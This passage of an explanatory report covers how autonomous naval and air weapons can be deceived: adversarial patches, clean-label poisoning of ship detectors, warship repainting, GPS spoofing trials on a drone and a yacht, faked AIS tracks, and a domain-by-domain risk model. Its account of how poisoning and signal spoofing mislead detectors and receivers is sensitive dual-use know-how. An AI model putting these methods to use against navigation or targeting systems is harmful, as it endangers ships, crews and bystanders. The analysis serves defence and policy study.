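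The researchers think a patch on a vessel's wheelhouse is more practical. They designed one without using the gradient. Their program kept the patterns that lowered the detector's confidence score most, then combined and altered them to make the next set. It tried roughly 2,000 patterns, 20 in each of 100 rounds. The resulting patch hid a vessel in rain and waves. The vessel had scored only 0.57 in those conditions without the patch, so the patch had to lower the score less than it would have on a clear day.

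The designer couldn't get the scores that this method needs from an enemy's boat, and would have to use a substitute model. The sea trials show that a backdoor can work outside the laboratory, but the evidence for a hiding patch comes from a digital image. The team gives no success rates for either attack, so the tests show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

### Poisoned pictures of harbour traffic

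The Plymouth backdoor changed labels, which a person checking the data might notice, whereas clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct. In principle, the attacker alters a correctly labelled picture of a boat so that its features inside the network resemble those of a raft, but the change is too slight for a person to notice. Training then teaches the model to connect raft-like features with the label "boat".

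Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*, tested an attack on pictures from Singapore's waters. They used K-means clustering to group similar objects and CAM to find the parts of each picture that most influenced the model. They then altered those parts, limiting the size of the change to 0.02, as in the missile-boat example. After they retrained YOLOv5 on a mixture of clean and altered pictures, its accuracy on rafts fell from 88.6% to 64.3%. Its accuracy on boats, kayaks and ferries changed by about two percentage points or less.

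Such a narrow failure would be hard to detect. If rafts made up 2% of the objects in an acceptance test, a fall of 24 points on rafts would lower overall accuracy by about half a point. To notice the fall, a developer would have to check accuracy for each class separately, in a test that included enough rafts.

However, the study is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Ingle and colleagues sometimes describe the intended confusion as rafts mistaken for boats and sometimes as boats mistaken for ferries. Their list of classes in the data doesn't include rafts. They also report that the model mistook 36.1% of rafts for boats, although with an accuracy of 64.3%, all errors together could make up at most 35.7%.

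Neither poisoning study tested how an attacker would get altered images into a navy's own collection. The Plymouth team had access to the developer's computer. An attacker has another route if a navy downloads public images or a ready-made model, though a filter may catch some of the altered images. Walter and colleagues trained a filter that found 71% of the poisoned images in their test, and 88% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Their poisoned images were simpler than a more careful attacker's might be.

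### The proposal to repaint warships

A 2022 essay from the U.S. Naval Institute, an association that publishes on naval affairs, proposes using these weaknesses to protect the fleet. It predicts that China will connect recognition software to satellites, drones and missiles. If a model has learned that destroyers are grey and container ships are black, blue or green, repainting a destroyer could make the model classify it as a container ship. A few well-placed patches of paint might be enough, much as pieces of tape have made a car's software misread a stop sign.

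The essay also suggests changing a ship's outline with removable structures, especially when it is near foreign ports or intelligence ships. Engineers would first test the designs in digital images against their best guess at the enemy's recognition model.

The later tests only partly support the proposal. Patches reduced detection of ships in overhead images, but Liu and colleagues found that small patches couldn't cover enough of a large hull. Making a warship pass for a merchant ship would probably be even harder, judging by Reifschneider's 420 failures. Repainting the whole hull might work better than a patch because the model may rely on the hull's usual colour, but a model trained on varied pictures may rely little on colour.

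The U.S. Naval Institute essay itself lists other obstacles. Paint on the sides of the hull doesn't help against a satellite or drone overhead, so the markings would have to cover the decks and superstructure as well. The fleet wouldn't know whether the enemy's model resembles the one the engineers attacked. Radar, sonar and receivers that detect a ship's transmissions can also find the ship long before any camera does.

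The essay urges the navy to start now because opponents are already collecting pictures of its ships. But if the ships display their new markings in peacetime, those opponents will photograph them too and add the pictures to their training data. Keeping the markings for wartime would preserve the surprise, but engineers would have fewer chances to test them at sea. Removable panels would be a reasonable compromise, since a crew could fit them shortly before they were needed.

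In 2022 the essay said that no public research existed on deceiving software that classifies radar signals. This is no longer true for radar images, since Reifschneider cites published attacks on ship detection in synthetic-aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected as an aircraft or satellite moves. Ordinary paint has little effect on such a picture, so a physical attack would need materials that reflect or absorb radar in the right places. Thermal cameras are difficult to deceive for a similar reason. A pattern must alter the heat the camera receives from the ship, and sunshine, engines and sea spray change that heat during the day.

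### From public detectors to secret weapons

The results apply best to cheap drones that rely only on daytime cameras, as the basic Hornet does, especially if their developers started from a public model. Bauza's collision software was of the same general kind. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Securing our oceans*, an article about Plymouth's research, describes systems that depend on a single input stream as particularly vulnerable.

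For a weapon with a secret model, the fall from 18–29% to 5–8% in Reifschneider's test is a better guide than the more striking figures for attackers with full knowledge. Even that result may overstate how well an attack would work, because all three of his detectors were trained on the same images. A navy's private images would differ from an enemy's, and its camera might too. On the other hand, a state can build many substitute models and run full-size trials on its own ships, which none of these researchers could do. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO air-power centre, adds that armed forces want to use autonomous systems in the areas that the enemy controls. The enemy has the time and freedom to prepare such attacks there.

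Several sensors can make hiding either harder or easier, depending on how the weapon combines them. Suppose a disguise has a 25% chance of fooling each of three sensors: an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a radar. Suppose also that the three succeed or fail independently. If one recognition is enough for the weapon to attack, the disguise must fool all three, and its chance of working is

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 1.6%.

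If the weapon attacks only when all three agree, fooling any one of them is enough, and the chance rises to

1 − 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 58%.

Designers may still want the stricter rule because it makes attacks on false targets less likely. With the same invented numbers, a dummy warship with a 25% chance of fooling each sensor would be attacked 58% of the time under the looser rule and 1.6% of the time under the stricter one.

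## False position and identity signals for ships and aircraft

A weapon with a clear view of its target can still attack in the wrong place, because it also depends on radio signals for its own position and for the identity of nearby ships and aircraft. Navigation satellites provide the position, and the ships and aircraft broadcast their identities. The civil versions of these signals mostly carry no proof of who sent them, so an attacker with a transmitter can imitate them without painting, covering or moving anything.

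### How a receiver calculates its position

Each satellite of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) transmits a coded signal containing the time and the satellite's orbit. The signal takes about 70 thousandths of a second to reach the ground. A receiver multiplies that travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A timing error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) changes the measured distance by about 300 metres, which is how far light travels in that time.

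The receiver's own clock isn't accurate to a microsecond. It therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside its three coordinates, and needs signals from at least four satellites to solve for all four. For each satellite,

measured range = true distance + c × b,

where c is the speed of light and b is the clock error.

A version with one dimension shows what an attacker has to change. Suppose the receiver is on a straight line between transmitters A and B, which are a distance D apart, and x is its distance from A. The measured ranges are x + cb and D − x + cb. Subtracting one from the other removes the clock error:

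x = (range A − range B + D) / 2.

If the attacker delays both signals by one microsecond, the receiver's calculated position stays the same and only its clock is wrong. Delaying only A's signal by one microsecond moves the calculated position by 150 metres, and delaying A's while advancing B's by one microsecond moves it by 300 metres. With real satellites, the size of the shift also depends on where they are in the sky.

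### Why a stronger counterfeit captures the receiver

GPS signals are fainter than the background radio noise by the time they reach the ground. The receiver finds each one by comparing what it picks up with a stored copy of that satellite's code, and then tracks the timing at which the two match. Civil codes are public, so an attacker can generate them, and the signal from a small transmitter nearby can arrive stronger than one from a satellite 20,000 kilometres away. If the counterfeit matches the real signal's timing at first, the receiver switches to the stronger signal without losing track. The attacker can then shift the timing gradually, which changes the position the receiver calculates.

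Counterfeit signals sent from a single antenna all take the same path to a receiver, so the delay is the same for each and affects only the receiver's clock. Every receiver that locks onto them therefore calculates the same false position, wherever it really is. Spoofing across an area can make dozens of ships appear at one spot, which is easy to notice. Steering one vehicle along a chosen route is more difficult, because the attacker has to know where it actually is.

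### The Texas tests on a drone and a yacht

Todd Humphreys led the best-known tests. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a trial at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012, held at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The target was the Hornet Mini, a small civilian drone unrelated to the Hornet used in Ukraine. While it hovered about 18 metres above the ground, a transmitter on a hilltop 620 metres away took over its GPS receiver with false signals. These made the drone appear to be drifting, so its software flew it in the opposite direction.

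In the last three trials, the false GPS signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so it dropped towards the ground. The drone measured its height only with an altimeter, which the attackers had not tampered with, but its software also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its next height. An independent sensor gives less protection than it appears to if false data can enter the same calculation another way.

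The team controlled the drone only briefly, with a safety pilot standing by. To steer it, they had to know its true position constantly, to within metres. Shepard and colleagues say that making a drone crash is much easier than controlling it precisely, and a crash may be enough for a defender who only wants to stop a weapon.

A year later the team ran a test on a 65-metre yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, in the Mediterranean. Bhatti and Humphreys report in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that they made the yacht's GPS position drift sideways at half a metre a second, as if a current were pushing it. The captain steered to correct the drift, which took the ship off course in the opposite direction while the display showed it inside its 200-metre safety margin. At that rate of drift, the ship was 200 metres off course after about seven minutes. The team then increased the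 drift to two metres a second and continued until the error reached 700 metres.

The researchers tested whether an alarm could have caught this. The alarm compared the GPS position with dead reckoning, a position calculated from the ship's compass and an assumed speed, since the speed log was broken. It missed the slow stage. In four of five runs, it caught the fast stage before the error reached 700 metres. The five runs differed only in when the checks began.

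A more sensitive alarm would not solve the problem, because real currents also push ships sideways and would keep setting it off. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated the best setting for a ship that can tolerate an error of three kilometres and one false alarm a month. With that setting, the alarm checks about every 100 minutes, long enough for a drift of half a metre a second to cover three kilometres. A well-chosen attack still has about a 67% chance of succeeding unnoticed.

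The yacht test shows less about attacks from a distance, since the transmitter was on the yacht, close to the GPS antennas. But it does show that an experienced crew who trust their display will steer themselves off course. The same thing happened by accident to the cruise liner Royal Majesty in 1995, when a GPS antenna cable came loose and her navigation system switched to dead reckoning without the crew realising. She drifted 31 kilometres off course and ran aground near Nantucket, after the crew had misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another.

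### Iran's disputed capture of a drone

In December 2011, Iran obtained a CIA surveillance drone with little damage. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's radio link and then spoofed its GPS, so that it landed in Iran while its software calculated that it was near its base in Afghanistan.

Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. They mention a conjecture that Iran jammed those signals and counterfeited the civil ones, which could have worked if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civil signals. No public evidence settles the matter, including the 2012 test, because the Hornet Mini had only a civil receiver. UT Austin's announcement, *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, calls that test the first known unequivocal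 demonstration that anyone could take over a drone by spoofing GPS signals.

### How ships and aircraft broadcast who they are

Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to avoid collisions. Each ship's transponder broadcasts an identity number, position, course and speed by radio, and any receiver in range can put the ship on a map. International rules require large merchant ships to carry AIS but exempt warships, which often switch it off. Aircraft use a similar system, ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), to send their identity and position about twice a second. Neither system authenticates its messages, so a receiver can't verify who sent them.

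Both systems normally take the position from satellite navigation, so a ship whose GPS receiver has locked on to false signals will broadcast a false position even if its crew are honest. A crew can also enter false data deliberately, and an outsider can invent messages for a ship that is somewhere else or doesn't exist.

In June 2021 somebody faked AIS tracks for two NATO warships. The tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odesa at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea. Harbour webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. The following month Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked with the environmental group SkyTruth, published evidence of similar false tracks for about 100 warships from several countries, going back to 2020. He compared some of them with satellite images,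 which showed empty water where AIS had placed a ship. Nobody has proved who faked the tracks.

The Sevastopol track was believable. Four days later, Defender actually sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces confronted the ship. Anyone who rejected the first track only because it was provocative would have been wrong to reject the second for the same reason.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

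The tanker Skipper is one of the best-documented recent cases at sea, because evidence independent of AIS contradicts its AIS track. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) compared the track with a radar image that a European satellite took on 6 July 2025. No vessel was visible at the position the tanker was broadcasting, although a ship 333 metres long should have been obvious. The false track later led towards Iraqi waters, while a tanker-tracking service placed the ship at Iran's Kharg Island oil terminal on 8 July.

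According to CSIS's *What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets*, another tanker, the Bella-1, repeatedly switched off its transponder and reappeared near the Azores as the Marinera, with a new identity number and flag, all within weeks. Software that recognised ships only by their broadcasts would have treated it as a different vessel.

It is harder to prove that spoofing caused an accident. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025, and the maritime data company Windward attributed this to GPS interference. In June 2025 the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz, where many ships were reporting interference, but the United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement. Nearby interference makes spoofing a plausible cause of both accidents but does not prove it.

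India's civil aviation minister confirmed to parliament in December 2025 that some flights approaching Delhi by satellite navigation had reported spoofing. The crews switched to contingency procedures. Conventional navigation aids kept working for the other runways, but a weapon over enemy territory has no such aids.

### How a false signal reaches a weapon

A false signal can mislead a weapon about its own position. If an attacker makes a missile calculate that it is 700 metres east of its true position, and the missile is aimed at fixed coordinates, it will strike 700 metres west of them. A weapon with a seeker may correct this error during its final approach if the target is still inside its search zone.

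False navigation data also undermines the geographic limits people set before launch. Suppose a navy permits a drone boat to attack only inside a box whose eastern edge is two kilometres west of a shipping lane. An attacker shifts the boat's calculated position three kilometres to the west. When the software places the boat at the eastern edge of the box, the boat is actually a kilometre inside the lane, among merchant ships, but the software still treats it as being within the permitted area.

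The error can then spread to other weapons. A drone calculates another vessel's coordinates by measuring its distance and direction and adding these to the drone's own position. If that position is wrong by three kilometres, so are the coordinates of every vessel the drone reports. A missile that flies to those coordinates will miss by the same distance, even if nobody has interfered with the missile's own navigation.

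Even when a weapon's own position is correct, a false broadcast can give it the wrong position or identity for other ships. A warship can protect itself by broadcasting a merchant identity if the software excludes ships that do so. If the software searches for a particular warship by its identity number, an enemy could transmit that number from beside a ferry to draw an attack on the ferry. No known attack has resulted from a false AIS track, but people do use AIS data to track military forces. In early 2026 a Chinese firm claimed to have located more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft by cross-checking ship and flight data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). American officials and former analysts doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications.

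### The Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded

A military's information about a target can be badly wrong even when no one has tried to deceive it. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that the report was false in a September article for CNN, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

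Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises a CNN report based on four anonymous sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, which commanders were used to trusting. Aircraft were already in the air and armed teams were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

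The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage and that the sources knew of similar earlier errors. Nobody has reported that China, Iran or anyone else planted false data, and the operation involved no autonomous weapon. The case is therefore evidence of an error in analysis rather than a successful deception.

The case is still relevant to deception because the error travelled so far. An essay excerpted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* uses it to warn against mixing classified intelligence with public data, which an enemy can corrupt. A forged manifest or a false AIS history could enter an analysis the same way the real manifest did. It is unknown whether the forgery would get as far, because the forger would also have to avoid contradicting the classified intercepts.

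### Protecting navigation signals

Encrypted military signals are the strongest protection against counterfeits, because an enemy can't generate the code without the secret key. The enemy can still jam the signals, or record and rebroadcast them with a delay. Designers therefore have to ensure that a weapon that loses the military signal doesn't switch to the civil one without warning, as some people suspect the American drone did in 2011. Military receivers also need keys, which are hard to protect in cheap drones that often come down in enemy territory.

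Civil signals can carry a digital signature that shows they came from a real satellite. Shepard and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the American proposals for such signatures were at least several years away and would leave five minutes between checks of each signal. Europe's Galileo satellites began offering signed navigation messages to all users in July 2025. These signatures protect a message's contents more than its arrival time, so an attacker who relays real signals with altered delays may still be able to change the position a receiver calculates.

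A receiver with two antennas can also detect counterfeit signals from a single transmitter, because they all arrive from one direction, while real signals arrive from satellites all over the sky. Bhatti and Humphreys consider this method especially promising for ships, where the extra size and cost matter less than on a small drone.

Inertial navigation uses no outside signal at all, but its errors grow with time. If an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.001 metres per second squared, the position error after t seconds is roughly

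½ × 0.001 × t².

With inertial sensors alone, the position error can reach 16 metres after a three-minute missile flight and 180 metres after ten minutes. A missile can therefore ignore satellite signals on a short flight with little loss of accuracy, while a drone that searches for hours needs some other way to correct its position. Inertial sensors can also reveal a sudden false jump in position, because they would have measured no matching acceleration. They are much worse at detecting a slow drift that looks like their own error.

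Terrain navigation can provide that correction by matching the ground below with a stored map. Aircraft and cruise missiles can do this over land, but the sea surface has no fixed landmarks. A ship could instead match the depth of the seabed with a map. Bhatti and Humphreys noted that detailed maps covered only a tiny fraction of the seabed, though coarser maps might give a ship's position to about ten metres where the depth varied enough.

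### Checking broadcasts against radar

Radar is the most direct check on an AIS or ADS-B message. If a ship broadcasts a position within radar range and no echo appears there, the message is probably false. This check would have exposed the phantom warships of 2021 to anyone with radar close enough. Satellite radar extends the check to the open sea, as in the Skipper's case, but satellites pass too infrequently for a weapon to rely on them.

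However, radar confirms only that something is there. If a real freighter broadcasts a destroyer's identity, it passes the check because the radar echo matches the reported position. Only the echo's size, a camera or a look from the bridge could reveal the false identity. Digital signatures on AIS messages would stop outsiders from inventing tracks, but a crew like the Skipper's could still sign a false position with their own valid key.

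The radar may also be wrong. Longo, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking (and Defending) the Maritime Radar System*, describe threats to the radar equipment of modern ships, whose sensors and computers constantly exchange data. An attacker inside that network might be able to add a radar echo that matches a false AIS track. Wright (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, lists false radar echoes and manipulated AIS identities among the threats to naval vessels. He adds that an experienced watchkeeper can often recognise a degraded sensor, but that uncrewed vessels are even less able to do so than inexperienced crews.

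Designers also have to decide how a weapon should treat an echo with no matching AIS broadcast. Warships often sail with AIS off, so a missing broadcast is a clue that a vessel may be military. But smugglers also switch it off, many small fishing boats never carry it, and jamming can prevent a civilian ship from reporting its position. If a weapon treated a missing broadcast as hostile, an enemy could endanger merchant ships simply by jamming them.

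## Are weapons at sea and in the air at greater risk?

The evidence doesn't establish that autonomous weapons carried by ships and aircraft generally run a higher risk of deception than weapons on land. Many well-known deceptions of weapons happened at sea or in the air, from the chaff that probably sent two Exocets into the Atlantic Conveyor to the decoy drones over Ukraine. But weapons that find their own targets have long been more common at sea and in the air, so one would expect more deceptions there even if every weapon ran the same risk. A higher risk is plausible for weapons that search alone, out of reach of anyone who could call them off, but much less plausible for weapons that a crew can watch and switch off.

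### Four questions behind the claim

Stated exactly, the claim is that a ship- or air-borne autonomous weapon is more likely than a comparable weapon on a ground vehicle to produce a wrong result because an enemy deceived its sensors. The wrong result may be an attack on a decoy or a bystander, or a real target that the weapon passes by. How often this happens depends on four things:

- exposure (N): the number of missions on which an enemy could deceive the weapon
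- attempts (a): the share of those missions on which an enemy tries
- success (s): the share of attempts that fool the weapon
- failure to catch (u): the share of successful deceptions that nobody stops in time

The expected number of wrong results is

N × a × s × u.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, Scharre (2016) applies the same reasoning to accidents. The number of accidents depends on the chance of one on each occasion and on the number of occasions.

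The four factors can have opposite effects on risk. As an invented example, suppose an enemy tries deception on 30% of missions both at sea and on land. It works only half as often at sea, but far fewer people there are in a position to notice.

| | Attempts | Success | Not caught | Chance per mission | Wrong results in 100 missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At sea | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.054 | 5.4 |
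| On land | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.036 | 3.6 |
| At sea, with half the successful deceptions caught | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.030 | 3.0 |

In the first comparison, the weapon at sea is at greater risk even though it is harder to fool. If people catch more than 40% of the successful deceptions at sea, the land weapon is at greater risk, even if the navy's recognition software stays the same. Differences in exposure can also reverse the order. If the land weapon carries out 200 missions for every 100 at sea, it produces 7.2 wrong results and the sea weapon produces 5.4.

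None of these figures measures harm. A diversion that sinks a container ship and one that wastes a missile on a wrecked pickup each count once. Scharre uses "risk" more broadly, to cover both the probability of a failure and its consequences. He concludes that autonomous weapons carry a different order of risk from semi-autonomous ones, mainly because they can do more damage before anyone intervenes. That conclusion compares degrees of autonomy, so it doesn't show that a weapon at sea is easier to deceive than one on land.

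### Exposure: an early start at sea and in the air

The argument from exposure starts with two American weapons from the Second World War. Fido, first used in 1943, was an air-dropped torpedo that listened for German submarines and steered towards them. The Bat, which followed in 1945, was a glide bomb that homed on ships by radar. Work (2021), a former American deputy secretary of defence, describes both in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* and notes that the Pentagon classes such weapons as semi-autonomous.

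Later naval weapons had more autonomy. CAPTOR, a mine that the United States introduced in 1979, lay anchored in deep water and listened for submarines. When it detected a hostile one, it released a torpedo without further human decision. The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which entered service in the early 1980s, flew along a bearing to the target's estimated distance. If it found nothing there, it searched the whole area that the target could have reached at top speed.

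Simple surroundings help to explain the early start. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the sea and air as far less complex than land, with few obstacles and fewer changes that designers can't foresee. They were writing about navigation, but the point largely applies to targeting, because clutter hinders automated recognition too.

Autonomous weapons on land have a long history too. Active protection systems, which detect a rocket or missile approaching an armoured vehicle and fire at it, date from 1978, a year before CAPTOR. But they engage only what is already flying at the vehicle, and armies have been more hesitant to let ground weapons look for targets. The South Korean manufacturer DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to detect, warn and shoot people by itself, but prospective customers asked for safeguards. The company says every user has since set the gun to require a human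 command.

Counts of military systems are a poor guide to how often an enemy has a chance to deceive an armed system. Of the 381 systems with some autonomous function that Boulanin and Verbruggen catalogued in 2017, 221 operated in the air, 68 at sea and 90 on the ground, which seems to support the claim that weapons at sea and in the air are at greater risk. But 195 of the 381 carried no weapons, and the catalogue left out torpedoes and most other guided munitions, which include many of the oldest naval examples. It also counted types of system, so a type with three prototypes had the same weight as one with thousands in service.

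Exposure also varies widely among weapons that fly. HARM, an American missile that homes on a radar its operator has already located, flies for about four and a half minutes. Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long. A difference that large within one domain could easily outweigh any average difference between domains.

A target ship can sail in any direction, so if the delay is ten times as long, the area to be searched is a hundred times as large. That area may contain one ship in mid-ocean but dozens in a busy strait, along with any decoys an enemy has placed among them.

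Even with good records, the choice of unit can change the answer. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Scharre reports that these were 2 of the Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in that campaign, so the rate was about one loss in 20,500 sorties. Neither loss involved deliberate deception, but the choice of unit would matter in the same way when comparing deceptions. For example, a loitering drone might look safer per hour in the air than a missile, but more dangerous per launch.

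### Where the weapon is and where its target is

"At sea" and "in the air" can describe either a weapon or its target. The Hornet drones that attack Russian supply roads fly, but the painted trucks and mannequins meant to fool them are on the ground. If these disguises work, a reader who sorts cases by weapon will count that as evidence that airborne weapons are vulnerable, while one who sorts by target will count it as evidence that deception is easy on land.

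| Weapon | Carrier or launch site | Surroundings of its targets | Human control once active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Ship | Sea surface | None during the search |
| CAPTOR | Seabed | Deep water | None |
| Harpy | Flies itself | Land | None in autonomous mode |
| Phalanx | Warship | Air and sea close to the ship | Crew aboard |
| Patriot | Ground battery | Air | Crew at the battery |
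| Active protection system | Armoured vehicle | Air close to the vehicle | Crew aboard, with very little time |

The argument about simple backgrounds depends on the target's surroundings, so it applies to the Tomahawk and CAPTOR but not to Harpy. The argument about broken radio links depends instead on the weapon's location. Most of the reasons for the claim therefore apply to only some of the weapons it covers. A drone searching a village for vehicles may face the worst combination, because it has the cluttered background of a land weapon and the vulnerable radio link of an aircraft.

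### How often an enemy tries

Warships and large aircraft are expensive and come in few types, which gives an enemy good reason to prepare a deception for each type. A navy facing two types of anti-ship missile can study both seekers for years. Decoys are standard equipment on warships, so a crew that detects a missile in time will probably try to deceive it.

High value doesn't necessarily mean more attempts, though, because the cost of trying matters as well. Suppose a ship worth $1 billion can launch a decoy that costs $1 million. The decoy is worth launching if it improves the ship's chance of survival by more than

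1 million / 1 billion = 0.1%.

Now suppose a truck and its cargo are worth $100,000 and a coat of paint costs $200. Painting is worthwhile if it improves the truck's chance of survival by more than 0.2 percentage points. All four prices are invented, but they illustrate why an army may disguise cheap trucks almost as readily as a navy protects its ships. An army also has many more trucks, and drivers can paint them without procurement approval.

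Alhajjar says that an enemy can prepare attacks in the areas it controls, a point that also appears in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. This ability helps the deceiver on land at least as much as at sea. Troops can spend weeks placing wrecks and dummies beside a road. A coastal state can prepare its harbours, islands and straits, but nobody can prepare the open ocean in the same way.

The rate of attempts also depends on the rate of success, since an enemy will repeat a trick that works. In the invented example, the attempt rate is 0.3 in both places, but deception works 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other. The attempt rates would be unlikely to stay equal unless the reward for a success was greater at sea.

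### How often an attempt works

Simple backgrounds make a weapon more accurate when no one is trying to deceive it, but they also provide fewer clues that a target is fake. On land, a system designed to use such clues might flag a truck as a possible decoy if it never leaves tracks or sits where no truck could be. On a flat sea, a seeker may have little information beyond the target's echo or image.

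In an invented example, a weapon searches an area containing two real targets and two decoys. On average, its software accepts 1.8 of the real targets and one of the decoys. At sea the area contains nothing else, so decoys make up 1 / 2.8, or 36%, of its matches. On land the area also contains 50 harmless objects, and the software accepts 2% of them, which adds one false match through ordinary error. Decoys then make up 26% of the matches, but 53% of the matches are wrong. The weapon on land makes more mistakes, although deception causes a smaller share of them. Someone who looked only at the causes of known mistakes might wrongly conclude that the weapon at sea was at greater risk.

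Clutter also helps the deceiver because an object among buildings and trees is easier to hide, and a cheap disguise only has to make it resemble one of the many harmless things nearby. At sea, a false target has to float, survive the weather and either stay where it is useful or follow a believable course. Open water also offers few places to put one. The crew of a threatened warship can avoid some of these difficulties by launching a decoy at the last moment, when it has to last only a minute or two.

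Before Phalanx fires at an object in the air, its software checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it is predicted to hit the ship and whether its speed falls within set limits. A decoy meant to draw fire from Phalanx must therefore fly at the ship at a suitable speed, and a decoy that can do that has much of what a real missile needs. The speed limits may instead help an enemy escape attention, because the system doesn't engage objects that are too fast or too slow, though crews can adjust the limits.

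Distance is another reason to expect greater risk, because crews at sea and in the air often have to identify an object from instruments long before they could see it. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew still mistook the airliner for a descending fighter. Work attributes the mistake to overload, since the ship was dealing with gunboats and possible air threats near a commercial airway. Nobody was trying to deceive the crew. The case shows that an observer at long range may have little information with which to correct a false belief, but it doesn't show that an autonomous system would have made the same mistake, because the automated data were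 right.

A large warship has more ways to check what a target is than most vehicles on land. It may have several radars, sonar, cameras and receivers that detect other ships' transmissions, and a decoy that fools one of them may not fool another. However, these sensors mainly help prevent mistakes in the decision to launch. A missile that has flown over the horizon usually has only its own seeker and the information it was launched with.

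Some missiles now carry detailed information about ships. The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile's library can include three-dimensional infrared models that operators make from photographs. Boulanin and Verbruggen report the manufacturer's claim that the missile has almost no chance of attacking a civilian ship by mistake. That claim concerns accidents and doesn't include a success rate for decoys that an enemy builds to match one of the models. Because there are few types of warship, designers can model each one in detail, but an enemy also knows exactly which ships a decoy has to resemble.

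### How often nobody stops it

The best argument that weapons at sea and in the air are at greater risk is that their communications can fail. Radio works badly under water, and enemies try to jam links to aircraft and surface vessels. A person who could recognise a decoy may never receive the weapon's sensor data, or may receive it but be unable to call the weapon off.

How a weapon behaves after losing its link depends on how people programmed it. Scharre distinguishes three arrangements. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people authorised beforehand, a "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one goes on selecting new targets. Two otherwise identical drone boats could therefore have very different rates of uncaught deception after the same jamming. Scharre also suggests that a person in a nearby aircraft or vessel could approve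 targets over a short-range link that resists jamming, which would preserve some supervision when contact with a distant headquarters fails.

Land weapons also lose their links. Drones over the front in Ukraine steer themselves during the final approach largely because jamming is common there. A ground robot behind a hill or inside a building may lose contact without any enemy action.

Speed is a weaker reason to treat sea and air separately. Incoming missiles often leave a ship's crew too little time to respond, but defences on land can also have little time. The British Rapier, a ground-based air defence system, takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, and an active protection system on a tank has even less time. A drone that searches the sea for hours may leave its operator plenty of time to examine a possible target, as long as the link between them works.

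In a case from Kosovo, a weapons officer called off a strike seconds before impact. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft set out to destroy a radar in Serbia. The crew of one launched an AGM-130, which a crew member steers using the view from its infrared sensor. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and appeared to show a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer announced that he was ditching the weapon in a field. The recording later showed an unmistakable church and no identifiable radar. Scharre uses the case to illustrate the different roles a human operator can perform. Nothing in it indicates deception, but the operator of an airborne weapon could catch a decoy in the same way.

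Crewed ships have a further advantage because the people supervising Phalanx are aboard, connected to the weapon by cable, and can physically disable it. Scharre notes that crewed bases and ground vehicles with similar systems share this advantage, while the supervisor of a remote weapon depends on software and a radio link that an enemy may attack.

The crew's ability to intervene helps only if they notice the mistake, and people under pressure often trust a machine too much. Whether they notice also depends on the type of deception. An operator who looks at the image may still see a ship that a painted pattern hides from the software, but a good radar decoy can fool both the operator and the software because both rely on the same echo.

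An uncaught rate of 0.9 is therefore believable for a missile that searches beyond the horizon with no link. That rate would be far too high for an attentive crew supervising a weapon on their own ship, at least when they have time to examine the target. How closely people can supervise the weapon probably matters more than whether it operates over water or land.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

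Identical weapons usually run identical software, so a trick that fools one may fool all of them. Human errors vary more. Scharre writes that one person's mistake can kill many people, but that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake.

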